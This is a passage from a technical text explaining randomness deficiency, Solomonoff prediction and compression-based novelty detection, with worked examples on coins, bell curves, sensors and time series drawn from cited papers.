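Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, explain how randomness deficiency helps with anomaly detection. Most detectors require choosing a feature in advance, such as distance from the mean, but often one knows what is odd about an observation only after seeing it. Picking the feature afterwards would normally invalidate the false-alarm rate. Averaging many e-tests avoids this problem. If a bank averages the values of 1,024 e-tests, the result is still an e-test, and it scores at most 10 bits below the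 best of them. The bank can commit to the average beforehand and look for the telling feature later. The universal test averages every semicomputable e-test, giving more weight to those with short programs.

Because of the constant, a test with a 500-bit program may need a score of more than 500 bits before the universal test is certain to register anything. Vovk (2019), in *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness*, values the algorithmic theory as a source of intuition but says that, strictly speaking, its results do not apply in practice, because they always involve unspecified constants. This is a fair criticism of universality, but it does not apply to the bound on false alarms.

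### What re-encoding does to the score

Suppose again that a computable map f rewrites every string without losing information. The model has to change to match, so the new model gives f(x) the probability that P gave x. The term −log₂ P(x) then stays the same, and by the invariance theorem, K changes by at most a constant that depends on f. Gács gives the example of writing whole numbers in decimal or in binary. This choice should hardly affect whether a number is random, and it changes the deficiency by at most a constant.

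If f loses information, the deficiency can still rise by at most a constant, which is about the length of the programs for f and P. Gács proves this for any computable map, and Levin called it the conservation of randomness. However, the map can lower the deficiency by any amount, as it may when a bank deletes the device from its login records.

Extra detail distorts the deficiency much less than it distorts complexity. The sensor noise that raised a small photograph's complexity by about 12,288 bits also adds 12,288 bits to its code length under P, if P treats those bits as noise, so the deficiency stays about the same.

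The cube inspectors are a harder case, because no lossless map connects their records once they have rounded them. Suppose a cube has a side of about 0.005 cm and both inspectors round to six decimal places. The inspector of sides records a figure with a probability of about 10^(−8), or 26.6 bits. A program can state that the first two decimals are zero and list the other four, which takes 13.3 bits plus a short instruction. The inspector of volumes records 0.000000, as for every cube with a side below 0.0079 cm. That record has a probability of 0.000063, or 14 bits, and a program needs only a short instruction to print it. Both inspectors therefore find a randomness deficiency of 13 or 14 bits, minus the length of the instruction, whereas by density the inspector of volumes considered the tiniest cubes the least novel of all. No theorem guarantees that two roundings will agree in this way,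 and on many reference machines the instruction would use up most of the 13 bits.

### Two strings of a hundred bits

The string 0101…01, in which 01 repeats 50 times, has a code length of 100 bits when P is a fair coin, as does every other string of 100 tosses. In a version of Python that prints the value of any expression, the program "01"*50 takes eight characters, or 64 bits, including the line break that marks its end. The deficiency is then at least 36 bits, so a fair coin would produce a deficiency this large less than once in 68 billion trials. If the program has to include a print command, it grows to 120 bits, which is longer than the 100-bit code, so it is no longer evidence that the string is unusual.

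Now suppose that P is a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.1, and that 30 of the 100 tosses come up 1 instead of the expected 10. Under P, each 1 takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.15 bits, so the whole string takes 110.3 bits. A shorter description gives the number of ones, which takes log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits, and then which arrangement of 30 ones occurred, which takes 84.6 bits. The total is 91.3 bits, 19 fewer than under P.

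| Ones in 100 tosses | Code length under P | Length of count plus arrangement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 50.6 | −3.7 |
| 30 | 110.3 | 91.3 | 19.0 |

The shortest program is at most a constant longer than the count and the arrangement, so the deficiency is at least the saving minus that constant. Ebtekar and Janzing's group use a simpler approximation for m tosses with a share q of ones:

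m · [ q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the relative entropy between the observed and expected shares. With m = 100, q = 0.3 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 22.2 bits, before corrections that grow with the logarithm of m. Unlike the table, it leaves out the 6.7 bits for the count, and its figure for the arrangement is 3.5 bits too high.

The string of 100 zeros is this coin's most probable outcome, so a detector that scores strings by their improbability would rank it as the least novel. Its saving is still positive, because the coin should give about ten ones in 100 flips and gave none.

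Many published detectors flag data that compress unusually badly, while the deficiency flags data with unusually short descriptions. The table shows how both can flag the same string. The string with 30 ones takes 91 bits to describe, against 51 for a typical string, so those detectors would flag it. The deficiency flags it too, because 91 bits is short compared with the string's code length under P, which is 110 bits, up from 47 for a typical string. Beyond the expected ten ones, each additional 1 adds 3.2 bits to the code length under P but fewer bits to the description of the arrangement. At 30 ones, the next one adds only 1.2 bits to that description. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that for a coin with p below one half, an unusually long description also implies a positive deficiency.

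This reconciliation relies on P making long descriptions rare. It fails completely under a fair coin, where every string has a code length of 100 bits and typical strings are already as complex as strings get, so bad compression is not unusual. Detectors that flag bad compression also miss the hundred zeros, which compress well. For the quiet sensor, noise scored 20 bits because its probability under P was only one in a million each second. If that probability had been one half, noise would have scored about 1 bit, even with descriptions just as long.

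### The middle of the bell curve

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that if P is a bell curve centred on zero, an observation of exactly zero is anomalous, even though no other value is more probable.

The deficiency depends on how precisely the data are recorded. With a standard deviation of 1 and six decimal places, the record 0.000000 has a probability of about 0.0000004, which corresponds to a code length of 21 bits. Other values near the centre have almost the same probability, but most, like 0.318274, have no description much shorter than their digits. Zero has a very short description, and its deficiency is 21 bits minus the length of that description. With only two decimal places, the code length would be 8 bits, and an exact zero would hardly be suspicious.

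I expect most engineers would agree once they think of the cause, since many instruments send an exact zero when they are unplugged.

 A model that allowed for unplugged instruments would give zero a higher probability, and the deficiency would disappear.

Values far from the centre also score highly. If the standard deviation is 1, a value z standard deviations from the centre has a deficiency of at least 0.72 z² − 2 log₂ z bits, up to a constant. At six standard deviations, this bound is about 21 bits. The square z² is also a valid e-test, because its average under the bell curve is exactly 1, but at six standard deviations it equals only 36, which gives log₂ 36 ≈ 5 bits.

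Coincidences between readings can be anomalous even when each reading is ordinary. Suppose that under P, ten sensors send independent 16-bit numbers, with all values equally likely, but a broken connection makes all ten send the same number. The code length under P is 160 bits. A program can state the number once and copy it, so the deficiency is about 144 bits minus the length of a short copying instruction.

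### Tracing an anomaly to its cause

In a large system, one fault usually sets off many alarms, and the engineer wants to know which part failed. Ebtekar and colleagues assume a causal network, a diagram in which each variable depends on its direct causes through its own mechanism. They prove that the deficiency of all the observations together equals, up to a constant, the sum of each variable's deficiency given its direct causes. The engineer can then inspect the part whose variable contributes most to the total.

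For one cause x and one effect y, the code lengths under P add up because the probability of the pair is P(x) times P(y given x). The complexities also add up, since one can describe x first and then use it to describe y. But the machine used for the joint score is given a description of the whole system, while the machine used to score x alone is given only the distribution of x. The scores therefore add up only if knowing the mechanism that turns x into y does not help to describe x, which is the assumption of independent mechanisms.

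The same paper shows how the assumption can fail. Let x be a string of n random bits, and let the mechanism flip the bits of x wherever a fixed random string s has a 1. If x equals s, the output is all zeros. The input looks random on its own, and the mechanism has worked perfectly, so both separate scores are about zero. Yet the pair has a deficiency of about n bits, because a description of the mechanism contains s, which determines both the input and the output. This would be an extraordinary coincidence in nature, but a fraudster who knew the mechanism could arrange it, so the assumption looks weakest in applications where someone is trying to avoid detection.

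Where the assumption holds, a weak anomaly cannot cause a strong one. If only one mechanism is anomalous, no variable in the network has a higher deficiency than that mechanism, up to a constant.

The paper's one small experiment used a chain of four variables, each equal to the previous one plus a random number between 0 and 1 with ten digits. In each run, the researchers picked one of the four at random and set all but one digit of its added number to zero. An addition of 0.3 is ordinary in size, but it turns 1.2748190356 into 1.5748190356, which has almost all the same digits. Since P gives every possible addition the same code length of 33 bits, the variable with the shortest description given its predecessor has the highest deficiency. To estimate the length of that description, the researchers compressed the two values together and subtracted the compressed length of the earlier one.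 They used Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces repeated stretches of text with references to earlier occurrences. This method identified the altered variable in all 100 runs, while guessing would have identified it in about 25.

That result is clean, but the problem was easy because the researchers knew P exactly and planted the kind of repetition that Lempel-Ziv compression is designed to find. They call it a toy scenario and describe their contribution as purely conceptual.

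### Extreme members of a simple set

A related inequality starts from an existing outlier detector and works back to complexity. Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, take a finite set S and any simple rule that ranks its members from the most extreme outlier downwards. If h(s) is the rank of the member s, then

K(s) ≤ K(h(s)) + K(S) + O(1).

The proof constructs a program that prints s by generating the set, ranking its members, and picking the one with rank h(s). If the set is simple and s is near the top, this program is short, so s has low complexity. In a set of 32,768 members, it takes about 15 bits to single out a typical member but almost none to single out the most extreme outlier. With P uniform over the set, the top outlier therefore has a deficiency of about 15 bits, minus a constant.

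This is informative about K(s) only if the set S is simple. A log of real measurements usually isn't, and K(S) is then much larger than the other terms. Giving the machine S in advance, just as it is given P in the definition of the deficiency, avoids the problem, because K(s given S) is at most K(h(s)) plus a constant for any set.

The converse is false, since a simple member need not be an outlier by any particular rule. Dingle and colleagues found this when trying to recover the starting value of a chaotic process from its final value. Each step backwards doubled the number of candidates, up to 32,768, and the true starting value had only one or two decimal places. Ranking the candidates by how many digits they had worked well. Ranking them by distance to their nearest neighbour, a common way to find outliers, did no better than chance for two of the four processes, because those two processes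 spread the candidates evenly and left no isolated points.

### Someone has to supply P

Even with an oracle that returned K exactly, we would still have to choose P. The deficiency measures how badly x fits a given P, and the theory provides no rule for choosing one. In the coin example, 30 ones in 100 tosses were anomalous for p = 0.1 but would be unremarkable for p = 0.3.

Choosing P after seeing the data makes the score worthless, because P can then put all its probability on x, which gives x a deficiency of about zero. Requiring P to be simple prevents this for complex observations, but it does not fully solve the problem. In 1981 Kolmogorov asked how common it is for an object to have no simple model under which it looks typical. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, studies this question for objects printed by a universal machine that runs on coin tosses.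 If the models are probability distributions with descriptions of up to α bits, the chance that the machine prints an object with no suitable model falls roughly as 2^(−α). So almost anything it prints is typical under *some* fairly simple P. If the models have to be finite sets, objects without a suitable model are much more common, and their probability falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

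A universal prior cannot serve as P either. Substituting 2^(−K(x)) for P(x) makes the two terms of the deficiency cancel, so every observation scores zero and none registers as novel. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* treats it as remarkable that all outcomes look random with respect to this prior.

An engineer who knows only the general form of P can test against a whole family of distributions at once by taking the smallest deficiency that any member gives. Against the family of all biased coins, 30 ones in 100 tosses are no longer novel, because a coin with p = 0.3 accounts for them. The alternating string is still novel, because no coin gives it a code length below 100 bits and its program takes 64, leaving a deficiency of at least 36 bits whatever the bias. Potapov and Kalnishkan show that for several standard families, including bell curves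 with a known spread and an unknown centre, it is enough to estimate the unknown number from the data, round it to a suitable grid, and test against that one distribution. This changes the result by at most a constant, though someone must still choose the family.

In practice, the engineer has to estimate P from past observations, and errors in P directly affect the score. If a fitted model makes a normal record 1,000 times less probable than it really is, the record's code length rises by about 10 bits, and its deficiency rises with it unless the error also changes the complexity. The bound on false alarms doesn't prevent this, because it covers only data drawn from P, not data drawn from the real source.

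## Universal prediction when the normal distribution is unknown

The randomness deficiency requires a model P of normal data, which is often unavailable. A detector can instead learn a model as the data arrive, predicting each item from the items before it and scoring the item by its surprise, −log₂ of its predicted probability. An item with a predicted probability of one in a million scores about 20 bits. The Solomonoff predictor is the most general method of this kind. It starts with every model that a program can approximate and shifts weight towards the models that have predicted well.

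### A mixture of every model

For a sequence of 0s and 1s, a model ν gives each string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. In an ordinary probability distribution, ν(x0) and ν(x1) add up to ν(x), since some symbol must follow x. The Solomonoff predictor also admits models, called semimeasures, in which they can add up to less. The shortfall can represent the probability that the sequence stops after x. Levin widened the class to include semimeasures because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, but a program can list all the semimeasures that programs can approximate from below.

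The predictor mixes these models and gives the simpler ones more weight:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all models ν,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. After a string x, the predicted probability of the symbol a is M(xa)/M(x). Dividing by M(x) does the learning. If one model gave the data so far twice the probability that another did, its weight relative to the other has doubled.

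M is a universal prior for sequences that may never end. As with m, one can also define such a prior by feeding coin tosses to a reference machine. This machine prints its output symbol by symbol, cannot erase anything, and need not halt. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Sterkenburg explains that this definition and the mixture definition give exactly the same class of priors, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights of the mixture.

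Ordinary Bayesian learning can also depend on how observations are represented, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates with black objects. Someone who records only whether an object is black, and considers all frequencies of black equally likely, starts with a probability of 1/2 that the first object is black. If the same person records black, white or coloured, and considers all combinations of frequencies equally likely, that probability is 1/3. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) change by at most a constant factor under any simple regrouping of this kind, although the constant again depends on the machine.

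### The price of not knowing the model

M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every model ν and every string x.

This property is called dominance, and m has it too. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it for machines, with the code length of a machine in place of K(ν). Taking logarithms gives

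−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The left side is the predictor's total surprise over x. The probabilities that the predictor assigns to successive symbols multiply to M(x), so their surprises add up to −log₂ M(x). The total therefore exceeds that of any rival model ν by at most K(ν) bits. Statisticians call this excess the regret. If a 500-bit program describes the true source, not knowing the source adds at most 500 bits to the total surprise, even over a billion symbols. The bound also holds for every individual string, whatever produced it.

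Solomonoff proved a related bound on errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose a computable distribution μ generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next symbol being 0, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

This follows from the regret bound. At each step, the squared difference is at most half the extra surprise expected under μ, measured with natural logarithms. The expected extra surprise adds up to at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) · ln 2 in natural units. (If M comes from a machine, both bounds hold up to a constant.) For the 500-bit source, the squared differences therefore add up to at most about 173 on average, so the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 17,300 steps on average.

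The bound does not determine when those errors will happen. Hutter reports a later result that bounds the errors still to come after n observations by the complexity of μ given those observations, plus K(n). In his example, every observation is the same picture, whose complexity is a million bits. The original bound allows on the order of a million errors, but after the first observation, the later bound allows only a small constant number more.

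### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of the theory answer the worry about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence. If a computable distribution μ generates the data, the predictions of M approach those of μ with probability one. This is true for every universal machine, so the predictions from different machines also approach each other.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a more general argument in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two predictors will almost surely come to agree about all future events if they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Priors from different machines meet this condition because each gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it.

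The argument in *Realism about the external world* (2026) relies only on predictions that hold on every universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s grows, the probability of another 1 approaches one. These predictions don't specify how long the run has to be before that probability is high. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which strongly favours the theory, concedes that the choice of prior can matter a great deal in short-term applications. Hutter also points out that the bounds on total error give "no guarantee on the next instance" after a fixed number of observations.

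A novelty verdict is about the next instance, and usually about a rare one. Convergence makes the difference between two probabilities small, but when both are tiny, a negligible difference can conceal a large error in the surprise. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give an example in which the nth symbol is 1 with probability 1/(2n³) and otherwise 0. This source has a 45 per cent chance of producing nothing but zeros forever. If it has produced only zeros so far, a 1 is far more surprising under the true distribution than under M:

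| Zeros seen | Surprise of a 1 under the true source, in bits | Surprise under M for most run lengths of this size, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| about a thousand | 31 | 10 to 17 |
| about a million | 61 | 20 to 29 |
| about a billion | 91 | 30 to 40 |

Both probabilities tend to zero, so their difference does too. But the probability M assigns to the rare symbol exceeds the true one by a factor that grows without limit, and so the gap between the scores also grows without limit.

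### A 1 after a million zeros

The figures for M come from Hutter's theorem that, after n zeros, the surprise of a 1 is K(n) bits, up to a constant. For each n, the mixture contains a model in which the sequence starts with n zeros and then changes. A program that specifies this model has to encode n, so the model's weight is about 2^(−K(n)).

One half of the proof applies to any history. We can take every program that prints the first n symbols and put the same instructions in front of it, which run the program until it has printed n symbols, then print a 1 and stop. These instructions take K(n) bits plus a constant. The longer programs therefore give the history followed by a 1 at least 2^(−K(n)) times the probability of the history alone, up to a constant factor. So the surprise of a 1 is at most K(n) plus a constant, and the same bound holds for a 0.

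The other half uses the fact that a sequence has at most one first 1, so the probabilities M(1), M(01), M(001) and so on add up to at most 1. They form a distribution over whole numbers that a program can approximate from below. Because 2^(−K(n)) is a universal prior for whole numbers, the probability of n zeros followed by a 1 is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). The probability of n zeros alone never falls below some fixed positive number, because a short program prints zeros forever. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of a 1 after n zeros, so the surprise is at least K(n) minus a constant.

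Most numbers near a million have a complexity of at least about 20 bits, and none has more than about 29, again up to a constant. Laplace's rule of succession, a much simpler method, gives almost the same answer. After n observations, it predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1)/(n + 2), so a 1 after a million zeros has a surprise of 19.9 bits. This is reasonable, since a million observations are hardly enough to tell whether an event happens once in ten million trials or once in a billion.

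The resemblance fails for simple numbers. A program can specify 1,048,576 (2²⁰) or a million in fewer bits than most numbers of that size, so a 1 is less surprising after a run of exactly that many zeros than after most runs of similar length. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but defends it by noting that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. The predicted probabilities of a 1 have a finite sum over the whole run of zeros, so large dips in surprise cannot occur too often. The dips also disappear if nobody knows exactly when the run began, as with sunrises.

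The unspecified constant is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to set a threshold. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so the figure of 20 bits is a poor guide to the score on any particular machine. The theorem does show how the score grows. Going from a million zeros to a trillion adds roughly 20 bits for most run lengths.

### A machine that expects the change

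If we build a favoured sequence into a universal machine, as before, the 1 can even become the expected continuation. Let V be a machine that first reads 20 bits. If they are all 1s, V runs the rest of the program as U would. Otherwise, it prints a million zeros followed by endless ones.

If coin tosses supply V's program, V prints the million zeros and then the ones with probability at least 1 − 2^(−20). So after a million zeros, a 1 has a surprise of almost zero on V, while another 0 has a surprise of at least 20 bits. A detector with a threshold of 19 bits would raise an alarm if the zeros continued and would miss the change to ones.

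V is universal and not especially contrived. It runs any of U's programs after a 20-bit prefix, and U can simulate V with an interpreter that contains the number 1,000,000 and a few instructions. More generally, mixing a universal prior with any model that a program can approximate from below gives another universal prior. Hutter and Muchnik use this step in their proofs, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes a lemma of this kind to Leike and Hutter.

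The predictions converge quickly here. If another 0 arrives, it rules out V's favoured sequence, and V and U make identical predictions from then on, but the detector has already raised a false alarm. If a 1 arrives instead, the detector has missed the anomaly, and later agreement with U does not correct that error. Another machine could put the expected change one position later.

### When the breakdown is simple

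The limit on surprise can make it a misleading measure of novelty even on a machine that nobody has rigged. The noisy sensor that sends only zeros when it breaks is an example. Once M has learned that the bits are normally random, each normal one-second record has a surprise of about 1,000 bits. A program can predict the breakdown by imitating the history up to the right second and then printing zeros. The surprise of the all-zero record is therefore at most K(n) plus a constant, where n is now the number of earlier records. After a million seconds, K(n) is at most about 29 bits, so the surprise score ranks the all-zero record as far less novel than a normal one.

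Using M as the model in the randomness deficiency would not help, because the two terms would almost cancel, as they do for any universal prior. An engineer could instead flag records with unusually low or unusually high surprise. This catches the broken sensor, but the engineer must decide what level of surprise is usual, which is part of what the predictor was supposed to learn.

### Random sequences that M mispredicts

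Convergence "with probability one" allows exceptions with total probability zero. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* claimed that convergence holds on exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences, which are those that pass every effective statistical test. Hutter and Muchnik found an error in the proof and constructed a counterexample.

The construction starts from a universal prior M and builds a sequence α one symbol at a time. The nth symbol is 0 if adding a 0 gives a string whose probability under M is at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M therefore gives no initial segment of α more probability than a fair coin does, so α is random with respect to the coin.

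Next they spread probability evenly over all the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Wherever α has a 0, a sequence that matches α up to that point but has a 1 there would come after α, so this model gives the 0 probability 1. A program can approximate the model from below, and mixing it with M gives another universal prior. If M has weight 1/9 in the mixture, the new prior gives a probability of at least 2/3 to each 0 in α that comes directly before a 1, although the correct probability is 1/2. This happens at about a quarter of all positions, no matter how far the sequence continues.

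Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal prior converges on every random sequence. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, showed that no universal mixture does. Sterkenburg adds that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

These results show that data can pass every statistical test and still not be predictable in this sense, but they matter little for novelty detection. A fair coin produces α with probability zero, and no program can print it. Even on α, the mispredicted zeros score at most 0.58 bits instead of 1, which would not trigger an alarm. Rare items and unfavourable machines cause much larger errors.

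### Every computable predictor misses a pattern

A program can approximate M from below, as it can m, but the predictions are harder to approximate. Each prediction is the ratio of two values of M, so an estimate of it can move either way as the computation continues. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate all the predictions from below. If one could, another program could write 1s until the estimated probability of a further 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give a 1 a probability above one half before every 0, which contradicts its convergence on every computable sequence. A detector that uses these predictions may therefore either raise or cancel an alarm as it computes for longer, whereas estimates of the randomness deficiency only rise.

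Any detector that people can build has to use a computable predictor, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every such predictor misses some computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. His argument uses diagonalisation to construct a sequence that contradicts the predictor at each step. The next symbol is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, given the symbols so far, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But each symbol had a predicted probability of at most one half, so the predictor gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n), and the endless sequence a probability of zero.

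For Laplace's rule, this procedure produces 01010101… when it starts with a 0, which is about the simplest pattern apart from a constant one. Laplace's rule counts zeros and ones and ignores their order, so it treats the alternating sequence like fair coin flips, however long it continues. If a symbol repeats after a million alternating symbols, the repeat has a surprise of about 1 bit.

A better detector could apply Laplace's rule to whether each symbol differs from the one before. After a million alternations, a repeated symbol would then have a surprise of about 20 bits. But this detector treats 00110011… like fair coin flips, because changes and repeats are equally common in that sequence. One can repair the detector to handle this pattern, but Putnam's procedure will then produce another that it misses.

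### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff's predictions depend on the machine and that nobody can compute them. Advocates of the theory answer the first objection by saying that the predictions converge, and the second by saying that they can be approximated. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that these two replies undermine each other.

Two computable approximations may use different machines or different ways of cutting off the search for programs. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but the sequences may differ. If they do, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply, and the approximations can disagree forever, as the two versions of Laplace's rule do on 01010101…. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart which implies that more shared evidence may even drive such predictors towards maximal disagreement. The guarantee of convergence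 therefore covers the universal predictors, which nobody can run, but not their computable approximations.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would also mean assuming that certain computable patterns never occur. The theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

A referee suggested another solution, which is to adopt the incomputable prior as one's real opinion and use the approximation only as a calculating aid. Disagreements between approximations would then not be disagreements between opinions. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior at all. Even if people can, the suggestion does not help an automatic detector, which raises alarms based on the numbers it computes.

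### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff thought his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for prediction even though it is incomputable. Many ideals in science and ethics are useful although nobody can meet them. We can approximate this ideal by limiting the length and running time of the programs, then raising the limits as computers improve.

Sterkenburg answers that this sense of approximation is too weak to guide anyone. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor is the only program that counts. Laplace's rule, which never detects an alternating pattern, therefore qualifies as an approximation to the ideal. The advice also leaves open which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to approximate, because the theory justifies them all by their success on every computable source, a property that every computable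 approximation loses. He thinks little remains of the advice except to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and that it would be more useful to examine the assumptions every real learning method must make.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a newer defence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length, and give up on an absolute notion of simplicity. Instead, they favour programs that are short for someone with access to all the information already available, such as stored files and existing software. They prove that a rival can outpredict this version of the Solomonoff predictor only to the extent that the rival's own code contains additional information about the data. For example, if the change does come after a million zeros, the machine V predicts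 better than U because V's designer built in that number.

This defence determines which predictor to approximate, though people with different information will get different answers. The approximations still do not succeed on every computable source. Ebtekar and colleagues also see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. But if any computable predictor counts as an approximation on some machine, this evidence is meaningful only relative to a machine chosen beforehand.

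Unlike the ideal, the regret bound needs neither a universal machine nor an incomputable mixture. Sterkenburg explains that it holds for a weighted mixture of any collection of predictors. As with the average of 1,024 e-tests, a bank that mixes 1,024 computable predictors equally loses at most 10 bits to the best of them. The bank can run this mixture, but it can only count on detecting patterns that at least one of the predictors can learn.

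## Detectors that flag what compresses badly

A bank that mixes 1,024 predictors first has to write them, but a file compressor such as gzip is a predictor that already exists. Gzip uses Lempel-Ziv compression, so it spends few bits on text that resembles what came before. The simplest compression-based novelty detector compresses the normal data, compresses them again with a new item x added at the end, and takes the difference:

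extra length of x = C(normal data followed by x) − C(normal data),

where C is the length of the compressor's output. A large extra length triggers an alarm.

Suppose the normal data are login records. If a new record repeats an old one, gzip can encode it in about three bytes, which give the distance back to the old record and the number of characters to copy. If the record names a device and a city that have never appeared before, gzip has to store those names character by character, which takes more bytes.

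The extra length is a computable substitute for surprise, and it has the same flaw. Both are lower when the noisy sensor breaks and outputs only zeros than when it works normally, so long codes indicate novelty only where normal data rarely need them.

### Two ways of dividing by length

Longer items usually add more bytes, so most published detectors divide by some measure of length. Eamonn Keogh, Stefano Lonardi and Chotirat Ratanamahatana presented the compression-based dissimilarity measure (CDM) at a conference in 2004. In the extended version by Keogh, Lonardi and colleagues (2007), *Compression-based data mining of sequential data*, the definition for two strings x and y is

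CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y)),

where xy is x followed by y. Unrelated strings score close to 1. With a perfect compressor, two long identical strings would score about one half.

The normalized compression distance (NCD), from Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − C(x)) / C(y),

where y is whichever string takes more bytes when compressed on its own. NCD approximates an ideal distance, the larger of K(x given y) and K(y given x) divided by the larger of K(x) and K(y). If any computable measure in a broad class finds two long strings similar, the ideal distance finds them similar too, up to a small error. Replacing K with a compressor makes the distance computable, but how much of this guarantee survives depends on how closely the compressor approximates K.

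CDM and NCD both depend on s = C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), the number of bytes saved by compressing the strings together. CDM is 1 − s/(C(x) + C(y)), and NCD is 1 − s/C(y). Both therefore measure how little the strings help to compress each other, which is not quite the same as how badly the new item compresses.

To see the difference, suppose that a long recording compresses to 100,000 bytes, and compare it with three short windows of readings:

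| Window | Bytes when compressed alone | Extra length in bytes | Bytes saved | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.9920 |
| Flat line | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.9998 |
| Noise | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1.0000 |

The flat line is the least novel of the three when measured by extra length. It is almost as novel as the noise when measured by NCD, and CDM gives practically the same values. NCD or CDM would therefore detect a dead sensor that extra length misses. But the flat line scores highly only because it compresses to 30 bytes on its own, so compressing it together with other data can save almost nothing. If the machine stood idle every night, its flat windows would be routine and would still score 0.9998.

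### Searching a time series

Keogh and colleagues offer two ways to find the oddest part of a time series. The first, which takes twelve lines of code, compares each half with the whole. The half that contains the oddity should resemble the whole less, so the program keeps the half with the higher CDM and repeats the procedure on it. Nine halvings narrow a series of 1,024 readings to two.

This search assumes exactly one anomaly, and it returns a location even if the series is entirely normal. In the early rounds, it has to detect a small anomaly in a large amount of normal data. In the last rounds, it compares files of only a few readings, where the compressor's fixed overhead takes up much of the space.

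The second search cuts the series into windows and gives each one a score of CDM(window, rest of the series). The user must choose the window size but learns how strongly each window stands out. To detect novelty relative to known normal data, the program can compare each window with a training sample instead of the rest of the series.

The researchers tested the second search against four rivals with three to six parameters each. They spent an hour of computing time and an hour of their own time tuning each rival on every problem. Their own method had to succeed with the first window size they tried, and with windows four times and one quarter that size.

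The compression method and two of its rivals found a single event planted in a noisy sine wave, though one of the rivals missed it in some runs. When the researchers then changed the wave's period by 5 per cent and flipped one half-wave upwards, the compression method found the flipped half-wave, but those two rivals flagged other places. On 20 benchmark series from the Aerospace Corporation, each with an anomaly planted at reading 500, the compression method located every anomaly to within 25 readings. In one series, the anomaly consisted of missing values, which crashed the rival programs.

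In a heart recording of 21,600 readings, the two windows with the highest scores matched the premature beats a cardiologist had marked, and none of the competing methods got this right. The last test used a video of an actor repeatedly drawing a replica gun, which the researchers converted into the position of her hand over time. The method singled out the moment when she missed the holster and doubled up laughing.

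These results made the approach well known, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The competing methods date from 2000 to 2005, the researchers chose most of the examples, and a few successes do not establish a false-alarm rate. The tests do show that a general-purpose compressor can find very different kinds of anomalies without a model of any of them.

### From numbers to letters

A file of decimal numbers contains patterns that have nothing to do with the measurements. Keogh and colleagues describe three electrocardiograms stored with 16 digits per reading. The first and third came from patients with the same heart irregularity. But the first and second had been recorded with eight digits, and a conversion tool had padded them with zeros. A comparison based on compression may rate the first two as most alike because they share long runs of zeros.

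To address this, they convert the readings into letters with a method called Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX). Suppose a window contains the readings 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9.

1. Subtract the mean, 5, and divide by the standard deviation, 2. This gives −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 2.
2. Cut the window into equal segments, here four, and average each one. This gives −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5.
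3. Replace each average with a letter, using cut-off points that would make all letters equally common under a bell curve. For three letters, the cut-off points are −0.43 and 0.43, so the window becomes aabc.

Step 1 removes any dependence on units, so a temperature series gives the same letters in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But it also hides some anomalies, because the letters stay the same if every reading in the window doubles. The invariance covers only shifts and changes of scale. If the instrument records the logarithm of each reading, as a decibel meter does, the same window becomes abbc.

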